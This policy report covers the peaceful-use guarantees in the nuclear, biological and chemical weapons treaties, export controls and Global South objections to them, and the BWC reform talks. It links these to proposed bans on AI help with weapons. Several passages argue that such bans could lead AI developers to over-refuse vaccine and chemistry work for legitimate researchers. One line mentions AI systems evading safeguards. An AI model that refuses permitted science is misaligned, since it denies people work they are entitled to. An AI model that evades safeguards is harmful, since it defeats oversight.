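# Peaceful-use guarantees and Global South objections to bans on AI weapons assistance

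## What do the weapons treaties promise about peaceful use, and what would an AI ban forbid?

Three treaties contain most of the international law against weapons of mass destruction. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans biological and toxin weapons, and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, bans chemical ones. Under each treaty, a government that renounces the weapon keeps the right to use the underlying physics, biology or chemistry for peaceful purposes such as medicine, farming and energy, and the other members promise to share equipment and knowledge.

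Many developing countries say that richer members have broken this promise, chiefly through export controls, the national rules that require a licence to send listed goods, software or know-how abroad. Some now extend the complaint to artificial intelligence. Some of the scientific help that AI systems can give could also be used to make weapons, and since 2024 scientists, campaigners and governments have proposed international limits. Whether the complaint applies to AI depends on what the treaties guarantee and what the limits would prohibit.

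### The nuclear template

The NPT came first, and the drafters of the later treaties borrowed from it. According to the treaty text on the UN disarmament office's page, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, states without nuclear weapons undertake not to make or acquire them and to accept inspections under the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, Article IV protects "the inalienable right of all the Parties" to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes without discrimination. All members also undertake to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Those able to help must contribute to peaceful nuclear work elsewhere, especially in states without nuclear weapons, and consider the needs of developing regions.

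Members hold this right only "in conformity with Articles I and II", that is, so long as they are neither seeking a bomb nor helping someone else to get one. Suppliers can point to this condition when governments that want technology point to the word "inalienable". The United States put the suppliers' case bluntly in a statement to an NPT conference, which appears on the New Paradigms Forum's *NPT Article IV* page. It dismissed as "spurious" the claims of certain states that others were wrongfully trying to stop their legitimate nuclear programmes.

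Article V of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty covered peaceful nuclear explosions, an idea that states have long since abandoned. It required the charge to states without nuclear weapons to be as low as possible and to exclude research and development costs. The later biological and chemical treaties have no rule this specific about the price of sharing.

### Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention

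Bulgaria and other Soviet-bloc states introduced cooperation language into the BWC drafts in 1971, two years into the negotiations, in a text that closely followed the NPT. Non-aligned states, including Brazil, then added a duty to cooperate in developing and applying biological discoveries. The addition seems to have met little opposition. It also gave governments that had never thought of building a biological weapon a reason beyond their own security to join.

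Those states' role in the negotiations has passed to the Non-Aligned Movement (NAM), a group of about 120 mostly developing countries that often bargains as a bloc on disarmament. The NAM overlaps heavily with the Global South, a loose name for developing countries. Countries in either group don't necessarily share a view, and developing countries' positions on AI differ.

Article X, as adopted, contains three duties:

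- Members undertake to facilitate, and have the right to take part in, "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for the peaceful use of biological agents and toxins.
- Members "in a position to do so" must also cooperate, alone or with others, in developing and applying biological discoveries to prevent disease or for other peaceful purposes.
- Members must implement the Convention in a way "designed to avoid hampering" one another's economic or technological development, or international cooperation in peaceful biology.

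Almost every phrase leaves room for argument. The article sets no amount of help and no deadline, and it creates no body to decide what is "possible" or who is "in a position" to give. Each government therefore applies its own reading and, unsurprisingly, tends to find itself in compliance. The duty to avoid hampering matters most for a ban, because it governs how members carry out the Convention itself. A government that restricts biological technology and cites the BWC as its reason has to square the restriction with that duty. (Whether an AI model counts as equipment or information under Article X is a separate and open question.)

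Article III bars members from transferring biological weapons, or the agents, toxins and equipment that the Convention bans, to any recipient, and from helping any state, group of states or international organisation make or acquire them. It is in tension with Article X because the same fermenter, virus culture or training course can serve a vaccine plant or a weapons programme. A supplier can therefore cite Article III to refuse a sale, and the buyer can cite Article X to object.

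Diplomats call such things dual-use, meaning they have both peaceful and hostile uses. *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (2026), an article by technology policy analyst James Lewis for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), illustrates how broad the category is. Restrictions on breweries were even considered in earlier efforts at biological arms control, because brewing equipment can also produce weapons. The United States once bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan by mistake, after satellite images and soil samples seemed to point to weapons work. Lewis was responding to a more recent case, in which American researchers used AI to design new viruses. The viruses attack bacteria such as E. coli and so might be used as medicine, but the news still prompted calls for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons.

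Inspections can ease this kind of suspicion, but the BWC has no inspections. *Biological weapons and health security threats*, a survey from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), counts 190 member states after Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told those members on 7 December 2026 that their treaty lacks a way to verify compliance, a permanent body to assess new science and a dedicated mechanism for cooperation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). International inspectors can give an exporter of nuclear equipment some assurance about the buyer, but an exporter of biological equipment has to rely on its own government's judgement, and the buyer has no neutral body to appeal to.

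### Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention

The chemical treaty came more than two decades later, and its drafters wrote the peaceful-use promise out at greater length. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XI* opens with a version of the duty to avoid hampering development, and then turns to specifics. Members:

- have the right to research, develop, produce, acquire, keep, transfer and use chemicals;
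- undertake to facilitate, and may take part in, the fullest possible exchange of chemicals, equipment and information for purposes the Convention allows;
- may not maintain among themselves restrictions "incompatible with the obligations undertaken" that would impede trade or the growth of chemical knowledge for peaceful purposes, including restrictions that rest on another international agreement;
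- may not use the Convention as grounds for measures that it does not itself provide for or permit;
- undertake to review their existing national regulations on trade in chemicals and make them consistent with the Convention's object and purpose.

The last three items, which have no counterpart in Article X, address trade barriers directly and require the state that maintains a barrier to review it. A chemist in a developing country therefore has a stronger claim on paper than a biologist does.

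However, Article XI bars only restrictions that are "incompatible" with the Convention. Since CWC members also promise never to assist with chemical weapons, a government can defend nearly any licence requirement as a way of keeping that promise. It can make the same defence under the duty to review regulations, because the Convention's "object and purpose" includes both the ban and the trade. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies the treaty, calls upholding the ban while promoting peaceful exchange "a very delicate balancing-act", and Article XI gives no rule for striking the balance.

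A majority in the UN General Assembly later took the general principle further in the resolution *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2022), which recognised an "inalienable right of all States" to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. The NPT had applied the word "inalienable" only to nuclear energy. The Assembly also noted "with concern" that undue restrictions on exports to developing countries persist, while accepting that nobody should abuse the right for proliferation. Such resolutions are recommendations, so this one adds political weight to the treaty articles but creates no new legal duty. It covers technology in general and does not mention AI.

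BWC members have gone further by making this concern a condition of their reform talks. When they set up a working group in 2022 to strengthen the treaty, they decided that new measures should support cooperation, research and development, "avoiding any negative impacts". The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) repeats those words. Any AI rule from the group would have to meet that condition, and because the group works by consensus, a single government could block it.

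### What a ban on AI help with weapons would forbid

A weapons-assistance prohibition is a rule, international or national, that AI systems must not help anyone build or use weapons of mass destruction or mount serious cyberattacks. The NPT already bars nuclear-weapon states from helping others acquire nuclear weapons, and BWC Article III does much the same for biological weapons. Those duties fall on governments, which decide on one shipment or training programme at a time. The new prohibition would cover AI systems, which answer enormous numbers of questions from strangers, and their developers have to decide in advance which ones the systems will refuse.

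None of the three treaties deals with cyberattacks, so their peaceful-use articles do not cover the cyber half of the definition. A government that objects to limits on AI help with hacking can argue that the limits are unfair or harm its own defences, but it cannot cite Article X or Article XI.

No international prohibition of this kind is binding today. The proposals differ a good deal in how close they come to one.

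The IDAIS *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is one of the early proposals for a ban. IDAIS, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, brings together Chinese and Western scientists. Their statement included a red line against AI systems that substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. That wording depends on uplift, the added ability to cause harm that a person gains from an AI system compared with other available means. If a library or a search engine would have served the person just as well, the uplift is small, even when the subject is alarming.

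The best-known proposal is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), launched that September by two civil society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including a former head of the OPCW and a former president of Colombia. They ask governments to agree on international red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The campaign offers examples of red lines but does not endorse any particular one. One example would bar companies from deploying any AI system that would "facilitate the development" of such weapons or breach the BWC or the CWC. Another covers the uncontrolled release of AI agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure.

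The two wordings would affect science quite differently. The IDAIS wording would require someone to measure how much a system adds to what a person could do without it. "Facilitate" sets a lower threshold, or at least a vaguer one, and an AI chemistry tutor could arguably meet it. The organisers leave the definition to later talks between scientists and diplomats. That is reasonable for a campaign, but it leaves open most of what a researcher in Nairobi or Dhaka would want to know.

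Governments have so far kept to testing and oversight. In September 2026 Finland's president published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a joint appeal that opens with AI systems that evade safeguards. The leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission backed it, seeking mandatory testing and possibly an international oversight body, as the journalist Ana-Maria Stanciuc reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). Two days after the appeal was published, the UN Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France argued there that AI makes dual-use cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain, while the White House science adviser warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the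 Security Council* (2026).

In November, nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Dutch government. It commits them to a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models, with particular attention to misuse in the cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear domains. It is a diplomatic statement and contains no ban. Of the nine governments, only Bahrain and Sierra Leone belong to the NAM. Later that month, five weeks before the Global Call's deadline, Guterres was still urging states to agree on "common baselines" for advanced AI and to work towards a multilateral framework, as Xinhua reported in *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

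Some doubt that a separate agreement is the right approach. The European Union's *Statement on New types of weapons of mass destruction, Transparency in Armaments* (2026) favours strengthening existing instruments over duplicating them. Lewis, writing for CEPA, considers calls for an AI agreement premature and would rather amend the non-proliferation treaties. He can imagine either a political pledge by the major powers not to use AI in research on advanced biological weapons, or a set of performance thresholds like those for payload and range in the missile-control regime. The pledge would hardly affect civilian scientists, but thresholds would, and Lewis thinks nobody yet understands AI well enough to set lasting ones.

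The limits now in use are voluntary. Several leading AI companies have written policies that require safeguards or a halt in development if a model reaches dangerous capabilities, and the organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* consider these policies red lines that are already partly in effect. The policies are not state measures under the BWC or the CWC, and a user denied access has no obvious treaty article to cite against the company.

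### The objection in its simplest form

The worry is that a ban on weapons help will become a reason to withhold AI for scientific work such as vaccine design or crop chemistry. A developer that faces penalties for helping a weapon-maker, and that cannot easily tell a weapon-maker from a virologist, has a motive to refuse both. The motive is strongest when the developer knows least about the person asking, and for companies based in the United States or Europe, that person may well work in a laboratory in a poorer country. A neutrally worded rule could therefore leave developing countries with worse scientific tools, even though no government openly calls for that.

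Supporters of a ban can fairly reply that the treaties already forbid help with these weapons and that no reading of Article X or Article XI creates a right to it. The disagreement is over assistance that comes close to what is forbidden, and here the present proposals offer anxious governments little reassurance. The Global Call's organisers want any future treaty to rest on a list of prohibitions, verification and an independent oversight body. They do not list a peaceful-use guarantee, which non-aligned states worked to strengthen in the BWC in 1971. Lewis would start outside the United Nations with a small number of negotiating parties, because he thinks each additional participant makes agreement harder. He may be right, but this would leave most of the countries with the grievance out of the negotiations.

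## Why do developing countries call export controls technology denial?

Non-aligned states wrote a duty to cooperate into the draft Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) in 1971 because they wanted help with development, but nobody settled who would decide on a particular sale. Arms-control researcher Gunnar Jeremias points out in *Options for International Cooperation under Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention* (Revill and Garzón Maceda, UN Institute for Disarmament Research, 2022) that BWC members, unlike those of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, never debated withholding technology from anyone. BWC members left it to groups of exporting countries, working outside the treaty, to control access. Critics call these controls technology denial, meaning that rich countries withhold civilian technology from poorer ones on security grounds.

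The complaint took some years to form. In 1974 developing countries used their majority at the United Nations to call for a new international economic order, and their interest in Article X grew with that campaign. They came to read the article less as a promise not to interfere and more as a duty to help. From the second review conference in 1986, members used their joint declarations to ask for training, scientific exchanges and more capacity to make vaccines. By then a group of mostly Western exporting countries was coordinating its controls on chemical sales.

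### How the Australia Group works

That group is the Australia Group. Australia, its permanent chair, described how it began in a reply for the Secretary-General's report A/77/96 to the UN General Assembly, for which 32 governments and the European Union gave their views on export controls in 2022. UN investigators had confirmed that Iraq was using chemical weapons against Iran. Iraq was also building a chemical industry with the help of engineering companies, most of which did not know what they were contributing to. In August 1984 Australia began to require licences for eight chemicals that Iraq wanted, and fourteen other countries brought in similar controls. But their lists differed, and Iraqi buyers used front companies and middlemen to shop around. In June 1985 the 15 countries met to align their lists.

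The Group has no treaty, and its decisions do not bind its members. Members agree by consensus on common lists of chemicals, disease agents, toxins and equipment, such as fermenters that hold 20 litres or more. Each government writes the lists into its own law. A company that wants to sell a listed item abroad applies to its government for a licence, and officials judge whether the buyer might divert the item to a weapons programme.

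Members also tell one another which sales they have refused. Under guidelines the Group adopted in 2002, a member that receives essentially the same order should consult the government that refused it before approving the sale. Otherwise a refused buyer could try another country. Under a catch-all clause, members also control unlisted items when they have reason to suspect a weapons purpose.

Pakistan gave the fullest account of the grievance in A/77/96. It argued that all members of the weapons treaties accept the same obligations, but their right to technology depends on a few exporters who wrote the rules among themselves. Pakistan accused those exporters of keeping lists, some of them unpublished, of countries and institutions whose orders they refuse by default, whatever inspections or assurances the buyer offers. It also accused them of using catch-all clauses to block ordinary goods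 that aren't on any control list. Egypt objected that the exporters had mostly set up their groups outside the UN's negotiating bodies and that the groups lack transparency.

Members of the Australia Group say that their export controls carry out Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). A government that has promised never to help anyone acquire biological weapons has to check what its companies sell, and Security Council resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every state to have export controls. Joining the BWC also doesn't prove that a country is complying with it. The Soviet Union, one of the three governments chosen to keep the treaty's official texts, ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme for most of the treaty's first two decades.

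Australia also argues that licensing officials who cannot exchange information with other governments will be more cautious, so weakening the Group would lead to more refusals. This is hard to test but plausible, because officials have far more to fear from wrongly approving a sale than from wrongly refusing one.

Whether the Group discriminates depends partly on which of its practices one considers. Australia says that it treats members and outsiders alike, and that joining gives no country a right to controlled goods. But the 15 founders were all Western countries or Japan, and outsiders have no vote on the lists. The Group has since grown to 42 countries plus the European Union, and its members describe it as open to any state that meets its published criteria. Italy was franker than most in its reply to the Secretary-General, saying that many countries would like to join the export-control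 groups but that the consensus rule "unfortunately makes increasing the membership quite difficult".

### The promise of 1992

In August 1992, as negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) were ending, several developing countries were unhappy that the Australia Group's export controls would remain in place under the treaty. Australia's ambassador, Paul O'Sullivan, then promised the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, on the Group's behalf, that Group members would review their controls in light of how the treaty was working, aiming to remove them for CWC members that fully complied.

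The Australia Group kept its export controls after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. Its members maintained that their licensing was consistent with Article XI of the convention. In the view of critics such as Iran and Pakistan, the exporters had secured the signatures they wanted without lifting the restrictions.

On a strict reading, the exporters promised only to review the controls, and they reserved the right to judge who was in full compliance. They can reasonably argue that the CWC's inspectors track listed chemicals, while the Group also controls equipment, such as corrosion-resistant reactors and pumps, for which the treaty has no list. But O'Sullivan had named removal as the aim, and nearly three decades after the treaty took effect, the Group's lists still apply to its members. A government that hears a similar assurance about AI has some reason to ask for it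 in the treaty text.

### The protocol that would have settled it

In 1995 BWC members began to negotiate a protocol, an additional agreement that would have given the treaty inspections and an organisation to run them. Cooperation was one of the four main topics in the negotiating mandate. It became one of the most fiercely contested, according to *BWC Article X* (2025), a study of the treaty's cooperation article that draws on interviews with delegations and experts.

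Non-aligned states wanted a Cooperation Committee to monitor and review what members did under Article X. Many delegations could accept a body that matched offers of training with requests. They objected to one that could prescribe new measures or judge whether a member was doing enough, because a finding against a country such as the United States would have turned a vague duty into something closer to a specific obligation.

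The dispute over transfers was worse. Most delegations accepted that export controls had some value in limiting the spread of weapons. But China and several others had proposed in 1994 that members drop all restrictions on trade among themselves, and critics questioned the need for export controls once inspections began. Others wanted to bring the controls under the treaty and have an international body rule on refused sales. Several Western governments refused to give such a body the final say.

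The underlying legal question, which Article III leaves open, was whether its duty falls on each government separately or on the members together. A government that answers for its own companies' exports needs the freedom to refuse a sale, but if the duty is shared, the other members have a fair claim to review the refusal.

Revill and Garzón Maceda describe how attempts at compromise failed. In November 2000 seven countries (China, Cuba, India, Indonesia, Iran, Mexico and Pakistan) proposed consultation and clarification as a first step when a government refuses a transfer. In 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, proposed a text under which the new organisation's council could review a complaint about Article X and perhaps make recommendations to the states involved, but could not overturn a refusal. In May 2001 China, Cuba, Indonesia, Iran, Libya, Pakistan and Sri Lanka called for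 a return to the earlier draft.

Two months later the United States rejected the protocol altogether. Its main objections were that inspections would not catch cheats and would expose military and commercial secrets. That November, John Bolton, then an under secretary of state, added that countries seeking weapons would have used the protocol to undermine export controls. The quarrel over transfers therefore contributed to the collapse of the talks, but they might well have failed without it.

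After the failure, exporters could still say that they had no reliable way to check a buyer, and buyers could reply that Washington had rejected the means of checking. Revill and Garzón Maceda find that interest in a procedure for disputed export refusals has grown since then, and the procedure is still part of the BWC negotiations.

### Two sentences that each side can quote

After the collapse, diplomats fell back on wording that everyone could accept. In the Article III sections of the declarations that closed the 2006, 2011 and 2016 review conferences, members called for "effective national export controls", so that governments would authorise transfers only for uses the treaty permits. They also agreed that they should not use Article III to restrict transfers for peaceful purposes under Article X, a formula that dates back to at least 1991.

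The two statements are compatible, but they don't resolve the tension between Articles III and X, and each side quotes the one that supports its position. Without verification, there is only the buyer's word for the intended use, and the declarations don't make anyone responsible for verifying it.

These declarations record what members have agreed the treaty means, and they carry political weight, but they do not amend it. Even this much agreement is hard to repeat. *BWC Article X* notes that the fifth review conference, which ended in 2002, and the ninth, in 2022, produced no such declaration.

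### How much do exporters refuse?

The exporters' best argument is that they turn down very little. Three of them gave figures in the report to the UN General Assembly:

| Exporter | Trade under control | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1% or less of global trade | A single-digit percentage of licence applications "across the decades" |
| European Union, 2019 | More than €50 billion, or 2.2% of exports outside the EU | 603 exports, or 0.02% of exports outside the EU |
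| Spain, 2020 | No figure given | 0.0206% of the value of goods exported outside the EU |

Some of these percentages look small because exporters calculate them as a share of all exports, including goods such as wine and cars that rarely need a licence. They are therefore a poor guide to a laboratory's chances of buying a controlled instrument. As a share of controlled trade alone, the EU's refusals are still low, at roughly 1%. The same figures imply that the average refused sale was worth about €750,000, much more than a university usually spends on reagents.

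China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs made two replies in its *Working Paper on UNGA Resolution “Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses”* (2024). The first was that the controlled 1% consists of cutting-edge equipment and technology, which poorer countries need most if they are to catch up. The second was that refusals fall mostly on developing countries and keep them at the low end of the world economy. The first reply is largely right about advanced technology, although the control lists also contain fairly ordinary chemicals and equipment. The second may also be right, but the ministry gave no data for it, and the exporters' totals do not show where the refused goods would have gone.

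Richard Lennane, who took part in the protocol talks as an Australian diplomat and later headed the BWC's small support unit, raises an objection that is more awkward for both sides. In Revill and Garzón Maceda's collection, he reports that health workers and researchers in many developing countries routinely struggle to get biological materials such as diagnostic reagents. A refused licence is almost never the cause. Suppliers may decide that a small order isn't worth the paperwork, even when approval is certain. If there is any doubt about approval, they often don't apply. Freight companies may also refuse to carry sensitive cargo, especially to less profitable destinations.

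If Lennane is right, the low refusal rates are accurate but leave out most of the problem, because the statistics don't include sales that nobody attempts. His account also weakens the charge of deliberate denial, since in it no official in Washington or Canberra has decided to keep reagents from a clinic. However, he offers experience rather than numbers, and one of his proposals was that BWC members set up a body to collect those numbers.

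Such a body would need to know how many refusals each country faces and in which fields, because the published totals mix biology with nuclear, missile and electronic goods. It would also need to survey suppliers about the orders they turned away. Even then, it could not tell how many of the refused buyers were honest. Some must have been, but officials refuse a sale when they see an unacceptable risk, and they rarely find out later whether the buyer was honest. Australia told the Secretary-General there was no evidence that exporters had ever refused a peaceful sale because of their work in the Group, but we would expect that evidence to be missing whether they had refused few honest buyers or many.

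### Sanctions and export controls

The most detailed complaints in A/77/96 concern sanctions. Many developing countries call these unilateral coercive measures, the UN term for sanctions that governments impose without the Security Council's authority. Cuba reported that it could not obtain 32 pieces of equipment and supplies for making and testing its COVID-19 vaccines in 2020, after regular suppliers such as Merck and Cytiva stopped shipping. It blamed the American embargo, which also covers foreign products with more than 10% American content. Cuba put the damage to its health sector at $198.3 million over nine months. It still developed its own vaccines, so the embargo seems to have delayed the work and made it more expensive without stopping it.

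Syria listed cancer-treatment machines that it could not repair and radioactive cobalt and iridium that it could not buy. Humanitarian exemptions existed, but banks, insurers and shipping companies would not risk using them, much as the freight companies Lennane describes avoid sensitive cargo. Exporters also had reason to be wary, because a cobalt source that treats tumours could go into a radiological bomb, and OPCW investigators have held Bashar al-Assad's government responsible for chemical attacks after Syria joined the CWC.

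Both countries described real hardship, if their figures are sound. Critics often treat sanctions and export controls as one policy of denial, and the distinction may not matter much to a hospital without spare parts. But it matters to anyone drafting a rule. Changing the Australia Group's lists, or even disbanding the group, would not lift sanctions such as the American embargo on Cuba, and suppliers would still face the same licensing paperwork if the sanctions were lifted.

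Developing countries disagree about export controls. The Philippines told the Secretary-General that it does not regard the export-control groups as an undue restriction, that it bases its own control list partly on theirs, and that it was considering joining one. It criticized only controls that a government imposes alone for political ends. Even China, which accused "certain States" of turning controls into a geopolitical weapon, said that it draws on the groups' lists.

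### India joins the Australia Group

India has both prompted export controls and been subject to them. In 1974 it tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and nuclear exporters responded by setting up the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In the 1980s India sought an American supercomputer to forecast the monsoon, but the United States would sell it only a weaker model under strict conditions. Indian engineers then built their own supercomputer. After India's nuclear tests in 1998, the United States put about 200 Indian organisations on a trade blacklist.

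Indian diplomats brought this experience to the BWC talks, where India was one of the seven countries behind the 2000 paper on refused transfers. Relations with Washington then improved, and in 2005 India passed a law on weapons of mass destruction that tightened its export controls. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the rule against nuclear trade with countries that do not accept full inspections. India joined the Australia Group in 2018, a few years after Mexico, another of the seven. They were the Group's newest members when Australia wrote to the Secretary-General.

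Australia presents India's admission to the Australia Group as proof that the Group is open to any state that meets its criteria. Pakistan sees the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 2008 exemption for India as favouritism, saying it let India buy foreign uranium for its power stations and keep all of its own for bombs. Pakistan has a strong point about the nuclear group, since India had neither joined the NPT nor given up its nuclear weapons. But India did meet the Australia Group's criteria, as an original CWC member that had declared its chemical weapons and finished destroying them by 2009.

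India's case is weaker evidence about biology than either side suggests. The best-known refusals concerned nuclear, space and computing technology, and India had no claim under the NPT's peaceful-use article because it was outside the treaty. Joining the Australia Group gave India a share in the exporters' information and a vote on what goes on the control lists. In 2022 Pakistan asked for something similar for all countries, with control lists that all treaty members negotiate and a UN procedure for reviewing refusals.

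## What are states now fighting over in the biological and chemical weapons treaties?

Since 2023 diplomats have continued the argument over refused exports in the BWC Working Group, which the treaty's members created at their 2022 review conference. Members asked the group to recommend ways to strengthen the treaty on seven topics, including verification, scientific developments and cooperation under Article X. They also asked it to design two permanent bodies. The cooperation mechanism would support peaceful biology in countries that ask for help, and the science mechanism would review new research and advise members on it. Members are due to consider the group's recommendations at their next review conference, in 2027.

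Richard Guthrie, who writes daily accounts of BWC meetings, describes how the group tracks agreement on its draft report in the BioWeapons Prevention Project's *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Text turns yellow once an informal group has agreed on it, and green once the full meeting has. Even green text is provisional, because governments can go back on any paragraph if they cannot agree on the whole report. By the end of the August 2026 session, 93.5% of the draft was green or yellow. This figure slightly overstates progress, because the remaining text included provisions on money, transfers and the role of consensus.

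Members had hoped to finish before the end of 2025. The December session closed without a final report, according to the BioWeapons Prevention Project's *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), and the chair called another for February 2026. More than one camp contributed to the delay. Iran and Russia had raised objections in the sessions before August, and in August the United States alone held out on at least two points.

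The treaty doesn't require the mechanisms for cooperation and science advice to go together, but diplomats treat them as a pair. In August they reordered paragraphs so that the two decisions would mirror each other. Pairing them gives a government that mostly wants one mechanism a reason to accept the other, but it also means a dispute over cooperation can hold up the science advice.

### How the cooperation mechanism would work

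The BWC Working Group's draft of October 2025 describes the cooperation mechanism in detail, and its main parts were still in place in August 2026. If a health ministry wanted to train laboratory staff to identify an unfamiliar virus, its government would submit a proposal with objectives, a timeline and a list of the resources needed. The treaty's small secretariat would advise on the design and ask other organisations whether they were already paying for similar work.

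A Steering Group of 20 countries, chosen for regional balance, would then review the proposals. A country with its own proposal under review should stay out of that discussion. The Steering Group would send its recommended projects to the Advisory Group, which would include all the treaty's members and meet for up to a day each year. The Advisory Group could approve the projects only as a single package, which would make it harder for one government to block an individual project it disliked, though it could still hold up the whole list.

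A trust fund would pay for the projects. The draft encourages the poorest countries and small island states to cover 5% of the cost of their own projects, and other recipients 10%. The secretariat would grow from four staff members to seven.

This body is much more modest than the Cooperation Committee that non-aligned states wanted in the 1990s. Iran and the NAM have continued to propose the older idea, but most governments now favour a mechanism that arranges help and does not judge compliance or rule on refused transfers. The draft allows members of the Advisory Group to discuss "opportunities and obstacles" to cooperation. If an exporter refused to sell a laboratory a controlled instrument, the laboratory's government could complain there but could not get the decision reversed.

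### Who pays, and who may give

States first disputed whether to finance the fund through assessed contributions, which are dues that every member must pay, or through voluntary ones. India reminded the August meeting that the discussion had started with assessed contributions and that negotiators had moved to voluntary ones in search of consensus. This was a large concession, because dues would have made cooperation a fixed cost of belonging to the treaty, as Article X's wording about a duty suggests it should be. With voluntary contributions, donors decide how much to give, and under the October 2025 draft they may also attach conditions on how the fund spends the money.

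The draft includes measures meant to offset some of the loss. Each review conference would set a target for the fund, and its president would hold a pledging conference. A member could choose to base its contribution on its share of the UN budget. But the draft guarantees money from dues only for the Steering Group's annual meeting, where projects would be discussed, and not for the projects themselves.

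That makes the choice of donors more important. The European Union is not a party to the BWC, although its member countries are. The Netherlands wanted the fund to accept EU money and said it was unlikely to contribute on its own if the EU could not. The United States objected to text allowing money from outside the treaty's membership. Everyone else who spoke in the full meeting on 18 August wanted a wider pool of donors. Guthrie found the American reasons unclear and thought they pointed to a change in US policy.

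India took a middle position, saying that members had to balance the need to attract donors against caution about where the money came from. The October draft would let the fund accept money from foundations, universities and companies. Any of these that gave at least 20% of the target could send an observer to speak in the Steering Group. The threshold would be 10% for governments and international organisations. A technology company could therefore speak in the Steering Group but not vote. A developing country might reasonably worry about that, but it might worry more that the fund would have no money.

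Canada and South Africa led the talks on these questions. On the last afternoon, South Africa reported no consensus on either the fund or the Steering Group, according to a machine-generated transcript from the United Nations (2026).

### Obstacles or challenges

Sanctions proved so divisive that the chair, Brazilian ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, took them out of the main debate on the second day. He asked India to consult on them, and Norway later joined as co-facilitator. They soon took on export refusals too, which raise many of the same complaints. Cuba said that delegates had focused too much on that one subject and that the text should cover all the difficulties developing countries face.

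Some of the argument was over single words. The facilitators proposed regular discussions of "opportunities and obstacles" to cooperation, and Australia wanted to replace "obstacles" with "challenges". "Obstacles" suggests barriers put up by other governments, such as sanctions or refused licences, while "challenges" could also include domestic problems such as a shortage of trained staff. Cuba, Belarus and Iran offered to accept both words. India pointed out that members had already agreed to "opportunities and obstacles" elsewhere in the report.

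Delegates also argued over whether the Advisory Group "may", "should" or "will" produce a factual report on cooperation. The United States and Germany preferred "may", the facilitators had written "should", and Iran wanted "will". France suggested keeping all three options open for now. Governments that complain of refusals could count on a written record of the discussion to cite at later meetings if the wording were "will", but their opponents could try to prevent one if it were "may".

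### The August argument over transfers

On 20 August India and Norway presented text about transfers of biological materials, equipment and knowledge. The United Nations (2026) has published a machine-made transcript of the debate. Some passages are garbled, but Guthrie's account for the BioWeapons Prevention Project confirms the main points of dispute.

One clause urged members to carry out the treaty without hampering development or international cooperation in biology for "purposes not prohibited under this Convention". Cuba asked for "peaceful purposes" instead, the wording of Article X. Meyer was reluctant and asked who would define a peaceful purpose, since countries might disagree about which work is peaceful. Iran supported Cuba, saying a section on cooperation should use familiar and positive language. No one insisted on the original, and the meeting accepted Cuba's wording.

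The phrase that Cuba removed is standard in the CWC, which defines it to cover industry, farming, research and medicine, as well as protection against chemical weapons, certain military uses and law enforcement. Under that wording, an exporter that objects to a sale should, at least in theory, be able to name the prohibition the buyer might breach. The word "peaceful" leaves more to the exporter's opinion, so it is a little surprising that Cuba and Iran, two of the most persistent critics of refused sales, wanted it. They gained a closer link to Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention, which gives members a right to take part in exchanges for peaceful purposes.

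In the BWC, the difference between the two phrases may be smaller than it looks. Article I bans biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", so someone must decide whether a purpose is peaceful to know whether it is prohibited. Meyer's question therefore applies to the wording he preferred as much as to Cuba's. In practice the exporting government answers it, and neither phrase would have changed that.

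A second clause, which caused more trouble, called on members to keep their national rules on international transfers consistent with "the objectives and provisions of the Convention". India said three earlier review conferences had agreed on this language. Russia proposed shortening it to "consistent with the Convention", and the United States agreed. The American delegate then suggested a new paragraph in which members would note that national controls on transfers of equipment, materials and technical information are important for preventing the spread of biological weapons.

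China responded by asking that national rules be consistent with Article X specifically, saying the American paragraph made this necessary. Iran agreed and wanted the clause to cover "export control regimes" by name.

These proposals would affect disputes over refused exports differently. If national rules must be consistent with the Convention as a whole, an exporter can defend a refusal under Article III, which prohibits helping anyone acquire biological weapons. The buyer can object that this is the wrong test if the rules need only be consistent with Article X. The American paragraph would have given exporters a statement in favour of controls, endorsed by every member, to cite. Iran's addition would have subjected the Australia Group's shared lists to the same test as national laws.

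None of these sentences would create a body to settle the complaint, but governments could quote them in later disputes, as they already quote the review conferences' declarations.

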